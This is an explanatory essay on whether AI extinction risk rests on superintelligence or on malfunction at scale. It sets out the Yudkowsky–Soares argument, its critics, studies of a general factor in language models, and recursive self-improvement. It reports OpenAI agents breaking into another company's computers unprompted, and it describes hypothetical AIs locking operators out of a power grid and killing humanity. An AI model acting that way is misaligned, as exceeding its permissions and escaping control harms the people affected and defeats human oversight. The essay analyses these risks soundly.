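# Does AI extinction risk depend on superintelligence, or is malfunction at scale the danger?

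## What is being disputed?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about the idea, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. In 2023 AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics object that the idea assumes, without much explanation, that a machine could think so much better than people that nobody could stop it. Some of these critics conclude that AI is safe enough. Others think that widely used AI that is unreliable and has authority to act is already a serious danger, and that the remedy is the kind of safety engineering that aviation has practised for decades.

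A superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, and none exists. An agent is an AI system that takes many actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that during 2026 people began setting up agents to compare insurance plans, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, while reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under stated conditions. For example, a route planner that sends one driver in fifty to the wrong town is unreliable. If it instead learned from customer ratings to send everybody along the scenic road because people rate it highly, it would be misaligned, even though it was perfectly consistent.

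Writers on AI are also loose about the size of the harm. Extinction means that everyone dies, while a catastrophe leaves survivors and has no agreed threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and practised forecasters, asked in spring 2026 about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, according to insider.gr, a Greek site relaying Bloomberg. Talking Points Memo uses "catastrophe" for something far smaller, in which a rogue AI system takes over the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locks the operators out, though it adds that "you probably find a way to get it back." Ordinary harm is smaller still, as when a search engine's AI vouches for a con man because he has planted his story across the web. Some authors count a permanent loss of human control as equivalent to extinction, even if everyone survives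 it.

### The argument for extinction

The best-known recent version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the book and sets out its reasoning, which comes to four premises:

1. AI comes to exceed humans by far.
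2. Its aims differ from ours.
3. It acts on those aims against us.
4. We fail to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to pull far ahead of humans partly because some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it. They add that AI systems could speed up AI research by automating it, and that no law of physics prevents machines from thinking better than brains do.

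They argue that the aims go wrong because of how engineers make these systems. A training program adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until its outputs score well. No one writes the model's behaviour line by line or can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new setting. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced, and ended up with people who crave ice cream. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could halt the process, run a clever test and make changes.

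An AI could act against people without hating them. It would have aims only in the sense that a chess program aims to win, by defending its pieces and laying traps, whatever does or doesn't go on inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training for success will produce this kind of goal-seeking behavior, and that a system with strange aims will have little use for people. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, illustrates how this could lead to extinction. In the darker of its endings, which the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an AI spreads factories and solar panels over grassland and ice, finds the remaining humans in the way, and kills them with biological weapons and drones.

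The book compares humanity resisting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. It argues that a superintelligence would think faster than people, copy itself within minutes and find strategies that no human can anticipate. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that better security at laboratories and AI companies would put real obstacles in a superintelligence's way.

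Whether AI will far exceed humans and whether we will fail to stop it both depend on the capability premise, that AI will think well enough to defeat all human resistance. The premises about what AI aims at and how it acts can also hold for a weak system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without being told to, but they posed no danger to humanity. A hostile machine of ordinary ability is something like a criminal with a data centre, and societies have ways of dealing with criminals. Without the capability premise, AI may still cause a crime wave, but the argument no longer supports the conclusion that it will cause extinction.

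Even if the capability premise is true, losing control of AI would not necessarily mean extinction. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace lays out the argument for AI risk in order to test it. That argument concludes only that badly motivated superhuman systems "would be capable of taking control over the future from humans". Getting from there to extinction requires the further claim that the systems would use their control to kill people, or would kill them as a side effect of something else.

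All four premises must be true for this route to end in extinction, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at 81%. At 70% each the product is 24%, and at 50% it is 6%. People whose final estimates differ widely may therefore disagree only moderately about each premise. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%. To reach that figure by this route alone, someone would have to give every premise nearly 99.9%.

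### Three separate claims

Objections to the argument tend to arrive in a bundle. Random Lengths News, in *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart* (2026), holds that AI "is not intelligent at all" and that its reckless use in critical work is what threatens us. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames reckless experiments by companies that chase superintelligence, and prescribes common-sense safety protocols. Three claims are mixed together in such pieces:

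- The capability premise is implausible.
- Malfunction at scale is dangerous whether or not the capability premise holds. (Malfunction at scale is harm from AI errors that wide deployment, speed, authority or shared causes multiply, without any plan by the AI.)
- We should treat AI danger as an engineering problem of reliability, instead of preparing for a hostile and superior mind.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks AI agents are "overhyped enterprise software", a view that Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes but does not share, would find the capability premise implausible. They may also see no great danger from malfunction, and little for safety engineers to fix, if they think the software's errors are about as alarming as a payroll system's.

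David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, even about whom to kill in a war. Someone who worries about malfunction in such decisions can also expect superintelligence soon and doubt that engineering will control it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason for that doubt. They argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one strong enough to kill everyone, so a good record with weak systems proves little about strong ones.

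The engineering claim can also be held on its own. An engineer at an AI company might find superintelligence entirely plausible and not worry about present-day errors, since the next version usually removes them. She might still think that superintelligence can be made safe the way aircraft are, by repeatedly testing for faults and fixing them. Kraus thinks this step-by-step approach could continue to work, provided that AI abilities do not jump suddenly at some threshold.

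The claims need to be kept separate because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Wrong drug doses, for example, don't show whether anyone can build a superintelligence, and they would still need correcting if superintelligence were proved impossible. The engineering claim is the most ambitious because of the word "instead". Whoever makes it has to show that reliability work covers the dangers people care about, and some of those are not malfunctions. Breakthrough Journal mentions governments and criminals who use AI as a tool, and a system can be reliable while following a criminal's instructions.

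### Who holds what

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all four premises with near certainty and want a treaty that shuts down research towards superintelligence everywhere. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped to write *AI 2027*, accepts them with much less confidence. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. In his June 2026 post *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gave even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Pinker rejects the capability premise and thinks the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his position, he does take bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents seriously, and his remedy is safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability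 and human control. He also admits that he underrated what language models could do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and favour resilience over drastic controls, which they think would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks that people who warn of imminent extinction have the timing wrong. Talking Points Memo reports that he regards catastrophes short of extinction as a real prospect.

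Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, thinks highly of what AI can do but finds the extinction argument absurd. He has argued that something like human-level general AI may already be here. But he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, mostly because he denies that these systems have goals of their own. He compares them to a toy that a child might choke on, which its maker should have tested.

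Researchers in the field are just as divided. In September 2026, AI Impacts published a survey conducted in December 2024. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a tenth of the people invited replied. A quarter of the respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Some sceptics reject all such estimates. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation Rand calls them "prophecies" that involve "critical untestable assumptions", the Los Angeles Times reports in *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), though he and his colleagues grant that extinction "cannot be ruled out".

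### How the dispute became public

According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Two days after Coxon's announcement, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

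Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that none of this was new. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google in 2023 to give much the same warning. The blog Noahpinion guesses at what had changed by September: the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, reports that AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, or just much better models. It also reports that sceptics across the political spectrum kept asking how exactly a superintelligent AI is supposed to kill everybody.

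On 20 September Alexander, frustrated by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport. He apologised for any offence but stood by his judgement that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied on his blog, agreeing that live debates are bad for finding the truth but calling Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He then answered the letter's arguments one at a time, starting with what intelligence is. On 15 October Alexander (2026) addressed the suspicion that AI companies spread the alarm to advertise their products or shut out competitors. He answered in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts outside the companies are just as worried.

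The alarm kept growing while they argued. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, reported that AI development at Anthropic, judged by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. On 23 November Pinker published his long answer to Alexander. He began with *AI 2027*'s description of the death of humanity and noted that 2027 was about six weeks away.

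## Can a machine have more intelligence than people?

The capability premise rests on the assumption that some minds can have more intelligence than others, and that a machine could have more than any person. Pinker doubts that this makes sense. In a passage of his September 2026 letter that Alexander quotes, he complained that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what it learns from observation and experiment.

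Pinker had given his reasons in a 2022 letter, where he defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He saw no reason to care whether the best self-driving car would also make a good babysitter. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI research will give us "better and better gadgets" but no machine that can solve every problem.

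The extinction argument needs a machine that can defeat people, not one that knows everything. A chess program can likewise beat the world champion without playing perfect chess. A more serious objection is that skill at one kind of problem may bring no skill at others. If so, a machine could be superhuman at chemistry but hopeless at planning, and people could exploit that weakness.

Alexander argues that words like "big" and "intelligent" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones. He cites a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to argue that no machine could ever be bigger than a human because size isn't a single quantity. Alexander gives the examples of a snake, which may be many feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble, which has a large surface but almost nothing in it. People can still see that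 a cruise ship is bigger than a person without having a theory of size.

A cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person because it is longer, taller, wider and heavier, so no one has to decide how many kilograms are worth a metre. Minds can be compared in the same way. If a machine did better than the best people at nearly every kind of mental work, it would be more intelligent in the sense that matters here, even without a common unit of intelligence. The idea of superintelligence therefore makes sense, whether or not anyone ever builds such a machine. Today's AI models are far ahead of people at some kinds of mental work and behind them at others, much as a snake can be longer than a person but thinner.

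### Two senses of the word

In 2021, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the extinction argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass people refers to general intelligence, which people use for all their thinking, including about what is worth wanting. The claim that a brilliant AI could have any aim, however pointless, refers only to skill at finding the means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might notice that its aim was pointless and drop it, and skill at finding means might never be enough for a machine to surpass people in general.

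The extinction argument can avoid the ambiguity by using "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at finding the means to an end. Pinker uses it this way in his 2022 letter, where he wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the system. If so, a machine could be excellent at reaching a goal that its makers would hate. Being able to reason about right and wrong wouldn't necessarily change this. A con man may understand why fraud is wrong, and that understanding helps him sound honest. On this reading, the argument depends on a machine being much better than people at reaching goals in a wide range of situations.

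In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to turn this sense of the word into a formula. They defined a machine's intelligence as its expected performance across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus describes a problem with this definition. An environment's simplicity depends on which formal computer is used to judge it, and there is no principled way to choose one. Hutter and Jan Leike found in 2015 that this choice can completely reorder the machines, and that an unlucky choice can put a machine that never does anything near the top.

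This supports Pinker's remark about environments, because it means nobody can rank minds neutrally across all possible worlds. But the extinction argument concerns only this world, where a machine that does nothing can't win a basketball game or break into a computer. The argument depends on whether the skills that are useful in this world tend to occur together, which researchers can measure.

### What a general factor is

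In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. Psychologists call it *g*, and IQ tests are based on it.

The invented scores below show how it works. Five AI systems take four tests, and each test has the same five scores in a different order to keep the arithmetic simple.

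| System | Translation | Maths | Coding | Essay writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

The systems rank in nearly the same order in translation, maths and coding. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation is 0.9 between translation and maths, 0.8 between translation and coding, and 0.6 between maths and coding. A single weighted average of the three scores can capture at most about 85% of the differences between the systems (the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, 2.54, divided by the number of tests). That figure would be 100% if the tests agreed perfectly and a third if they were uncorrelated. Someone who knows a system's weighted average can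 therefore guess all three of its scores fairly well.

Essay writing does not fit the pattern, because system A writes the best essays but ranks at or near the bottom on everything else. When the statistician includes this fourth test, the share falls to about 64%. The size of a general factor therefore depends on which tests are used, and testers who leave out essays will miss system A's writing ability.

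Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the general factor of intelligence accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation among people, and that researchers have also found one in orangutans, dogs and deer. Alexander cites similar work on rats, primates and birds, and studies that compare species.

For language models he relies on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). He says it found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark", meaning any standard test for AI models. The paper's actual result is narrower. It covered 77 models that had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and eight benchmarks on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, school maths and programming.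 One factor explained nearly 80% of the variance across those eight benchmarks taken together. It could explain much less of the variance on any one of them, and the figure doesn't cover benchmarks outside the study. Two further factors, which give extra weight to reasoning and to programming, brought the total to about 97%.

Other papers, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), also report a strong general factor, using different models and tests.

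| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All four figures are higher than the human one, but this doesn't mean that models have a purer kind of intelligence than people. One reason is that the figures partly reflect release dates. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show high correlations whatever the tests have in common. To check how much this matters, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the improvement over time on each test, then analysed only how far each model stood above or below the line. The general factor's share fell from 90% to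 77%, so release dates explain some of the pattern but far from all of it.

Overlapping tests are another possible reason. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes the strong general factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If overlap were the only reason, benchmarks on different subjects should agree much less than benchmarks on the same subject. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So among the models and tests studied, skills do tend to go together, much as Alexander says.

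This pattern may be weakening. On a set of four tests, Krakauer found that the general factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the 64% figure rests on four models, and he admits that so few cannot confirm the change. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second, weaker factor, of only borderline statistical significance, that separates models good at working as agents from models good at vision and, apparently, maths.

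### What the factor cannot show

Epoch AI used these correlations to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks and fits an S-shaped curve to each one, which converts a value on the index into an expected score on that benchmark. Alexander calls the index "a sort of IQ-type number for AI". Epoch describes the underlying method more modestly in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, as "just an early attempt".

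The comparison with IQ is apt, and IQ's weakness applies here too. Notes from the Circus points out that a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, because IQ only measures how far someone is from the average. The scale has no zero. The Mohs scale, which geologists use for minerals, is similar in that it ranks them by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

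*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection to the Epoch index, whose steps depend on assumptions in the statistical model. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A straight line on a chart of the index doesn't show that intelligence is growing by equal amounts. The same problem affects forecasts like Leopold Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and argued that extending the line gives general AI by 2027. Nobody has shown that those school levels are equal distances apart, or even lie on one line.

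Diamond scratches corundum no matter how much harder it is. Similarly, we only need to rank machines and people by intelligence to say that a machine would beat people. We would need to measure the gap between them to say how soon that will happen or by how much the machine would win.

Finding a general factor also doesn't establish what causes it. Pinker accepts that *g* is real, and compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the usual pattern of test scores could arise without any common source. If separate abilities help one another develop, a child who improves at one will tend to improve at the rest. Krakauer points out that the correlations among AI models could likewise come from the models' shared design or merely from similar training text.

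With machines, however, we can look at what the engineers changed. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, each doubling of the computing used in training adds roughly the same amount to the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models score higher too, with diminishing returns. The general factor may not explain how a model works, but developers know how to build models that have more of it. Alexander suspects that computing and data do for AI what the number of neurons does for animals, though he calls this speculative and doesn't rest his case on it.

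It is harder to know how far the factor extends beyond the tests. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* (2026) argues that intelligence tests contain only clearly defined problems with checkable answers, and that models have made no progress on problems like "How do I live a good life?" On this view, psychologists keep finding *g* because they keep testing the same kind of problem. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether models have something like intelligence or only achievement. A student who has memorised years of past papers, for example, may do well in every exam but badly in the job that follows.

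Ruan and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this worry. They predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 and tests in which the models didn't act as agents. The general skill carried over to a new kind of work. But someone could still mark that work, so we can't conclude much from the result about good lives or good essays.

None of these studies compares machines with people, either. Researchers use one factor to rank people and a separate one to rank models. Putting both on one scale requires giving them the same tests. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, and others are the reverse, so either side can score higher on average depending on the mix. Hanania suggested to Pinker that the long quarrel over *g* has primed people to see intelligence as a single scale that covers every species and machines too. He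 may well be right about how people came by the idea. Either way, a claim that some AI has more intelligence than people needs checking task by task.

### The sceptics' predictions

In 2022 Pinker, Alexander, Gary Marcus and several others argued by email about GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's most capable language models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part, described the two camps in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by the model's abilities. Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the writer Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by its blunders, though Hofstadter was still terrified of what such systems might become.

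Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought that huge amounts of training text could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He also said that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. A year later, according to Alexander, Pinker noted that chatbots still couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially.

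Alexander was right about the improvement. GPT-4 could count the trophies. In Krakauer's data, scores on a competition maths benchmark rise by about 34 percentage points a year. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the Epoch index, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167. In October, a few years after these systems were failing to add one trophy to two, OpenAI published solutions to open problems in mathematics. *AI #189*, by the commentator Zvi, counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 problems, with an average of three hours of computing for each. OpenAI warned that the proofs no computer had checked could contain errors.

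Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models, IT之家 reports. He had already acknowledged in 2022 that his intuitions about what large networks could do were wrong.

He can still say that his main point survives, since he wrote in 2022 that even if larger models avoided the blunders, this wouldn't show that they were approaching general intelligence, a concept he considers meaningless. That protects his view from the evidence, but it also means the view can't predict what the next model will be unable to do, so it gives no reason to feel safe. Based on the record, Alexander expects each generation to be better than the last until progress levels off at some point, and he sees no good argument for putting that point just below human ability. Such a limit may still exist without anyone having found it yet.

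Pinker may also have been partly right about method. He had asked whether making the same networks larger would be enough, or whether engineers would have to add different mechanisms. Since late 2024, developers have achieved much of the improvement by letting models reason longer before answering and giving them tools. A sceptic can fairly count that as more than scaling. But it makes little difference to the danger, because a machine that outperforms people is about as dangerous if it needs tools, such as a calculator, to do so.

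Alexander chose the quotations himself, so his account of who was right calls for some caution. The dates of the boldest forecasts on his side, including Aschenbrenner's 2027, haven't arrived yet. Some of the weaknesses that critics point to have also persisted. Pinker noted that GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words of training, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child speaks well after about three years. This is good evidence that the model didn't learn language as people do, but it gives little reason to think the model will stay behind them. As Pinker wrote in the same letter, an artificial system can outdo a natural one by working differently, as aeroplanes do.

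Writing is a better case for the sceptics. Experimental History finds that models have mastered grammar, but that their prose still has a hole "as big as it was in 2022". Alexander grants that models are uneven, but replies that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually beat people even at the things it does relatively badly. That follows only if the weak skills improve along with the strong ones, and there is no agreed score for good prose that would settle whether they do. According to Experimental History, the lack of a score is also why developers can't train the skill. If so, models will improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which are also the skills people use to build AI.

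## By what means would a machine think better than people?

Even someone who accepts that superintelligence makes sense as an idea can ask how anybody would build it. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains that the people who warn about it don't explain this. He says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a similar complaint that Pinker made that year. He accused people who fear AI of building a long chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

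People have proposed several mechanisms, some much better understood than others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three ways for a machine to outthink people. It could do what a human mind does but much faster, it could consist of a great many minds working together, or its thinking could be better in quality, as human thinking is better than a chimpanzee's.

### Speed and number

Machines could gain an advantage over people in speed and number without any new science. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so a company can run as many copies as it has chips for. Each copy has all the original's knowledge from the start, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and educate. Unlike brains, chips also keep getting faster. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk that sets out Bostrom's premises before attacking them, compares evolution's limits on thought to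 its limits on running. Before the industrial age, a cheetah might have seemed as fast as anything could be, but people later built motorcycles, which evolution could not have produced.

Suppose a company has an AI system that thinks as well as a good researcher, and runs 100,000 copies at ten times human speed. Together, the copies do a million researcher-years of thinking every year, but progress may speed up by far less than a million times. If each step of a ten-year project depends on the one before, tenfold speed cuts the project to one year, and the other 99,999 copies don't help.

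Most projects fall in between. If 5% of the work must be done in sequence and the copies can divide the rest, 100,000 copies finish about 20 times as fast as one. Running each copy ten times faster raises that to about 200 times, far short of a millionfold gain. If the 5% consists of waiting for something that thinking can't speed up, such as cells growing in a dish, the total gain stays below 20 times. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, researchers at Anthropic expect it to apply even in a world dominated by self-improving AI.

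*AI 2027* also assumes that progress speeds up by much less than the labor grows. In that scenario, a company runs 200,000 copies of a model, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed. That is equivalent to 1.5 million top programmers working at human speed, but the company's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before.

The product also leaves out the quality of the thinking. A hundred thousand chess novices don't add up to a grandmaster. Copies of one model have a further handicap, because they share the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes, while a hundred thousand people would make different ones.

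### Better thinking

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, which gives them no obvious way to think better than the writers did. Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on a further stage of training, in which the model attempts each problem many times. A program checks each attempt, for example by running the code the model wrote or comparing its result with a known answer. Training then adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

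The checker only has to recognise a good answer, so nobody needs to show the model how to find one. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It then won 100 games to nil against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Longer computation helps for a related reason. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once. The company still needs a checker to tell which answers to keep, since on average only about five of the 500 will be right.

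OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The Korea Times points out that only three years earlier the company had called its models good at grade-school maths. If the solution is correct, the models can't have copied it from their training text, because nobody had solved the problem before.

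The method can only reinforce what a model manages at least occasionally, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. The method also needs a good checker, and writing lacks one.

The Korea Times uses the race to build an aeroplane to make the same point about feedback. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built the plane that flew. AI has likewise done best at coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where answers come back quickly and are clearly right or wrong, whereas a cancer treatment takes years to test. The article concludes that AI will run out of problems with good feedback and be left with those where intelligence helps less.

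This may underrate how many problems people can make checkable. Mathematicians used to check all proofs by hand, but they have since developed formal languages that let a computer check every step. Something similar may happen in other fields, though it is hard to imagine for a question like whether a country should go to war.

The complaint about a missing mechanism is therefore strongest against the claim that machines will think better than people, not just faster or in greater numbers. Engineers can point to chips to explain the speed and to copyable files to explain the numbers. But they can define superintelligence only by its results, which doesn't tell us what such a machine would do differently. Soares himself told Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that "nobody knows quite why" a trained model can hold a conversation.

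That ignorance helps the sceptics less than it may seem to. Nobody could have explained in advance how GPT-4 would learn to count trophies, but it learned anyway. The same ignorance also makes it hard to say which skills will improve next. Alexander claims in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that models better at translation and forecasting are also better at "fuzzy" skills such as executive function and awareness of their situation. If he is right, training on checkable problems may improve judgement too, but the study he cites for a general factor didn't test this.

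### Machines that improve machines

Bostrom thought that any of his three forms could eventually produce the others. A large number of fast, ordinary minds could do AI research until they learned to build better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 partly because AI might soon improve itself without human help.

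Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes *k* times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months a given number of doublings takes in total.

| *k* | 1 doubling | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 20 | 26 | 33 | 39 |
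| 1 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 60 | 120 |
| 1.3 | 12 | 28 | 48 | 109 | 511 |

At *k* = 0.7, the waiting times are 12 months, 8.4, 5.9 and so on. Their total stays below 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, no matter how many doublings there are. At *k* = 1.3, the tenth doubling arrives after more than 42 years. A modest difference in *k* therefore determines whether the formula predicts an explosion or a slowdown, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect one value rather than another.

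The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Science, for example, produces instruments and methods that make more science possible, yet he thought it advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He also denied that intelligence sits inside a single brain. People depend on language, books, tools and one another, and no individual has ever designed a mind better than their own.

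The philosopher David Thorstad gave a more systematic version in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of a process holds up the rest, and that computing will run into physical limits. He added that decades of exponential growth in computing power had brought only steady gains at tasks like chess and weather forecasting. In his view, predictions of long-lasting acceleration need very strong evidence, which defenders of the singularity hypothesis hadn't supplied.

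The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A better chip helps its designers somewhat, but it can't do their research for them. If AI can do AI research, each improvement also adds to the supply of researchers, without the 25 years it takes for a person to grow up. The evidence from Chollet's scientists and Bloom's engineers shows how quickly research gets harder, but not whether AI's help can outweigh that.

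### Is the feedback strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure this by tracking algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months.

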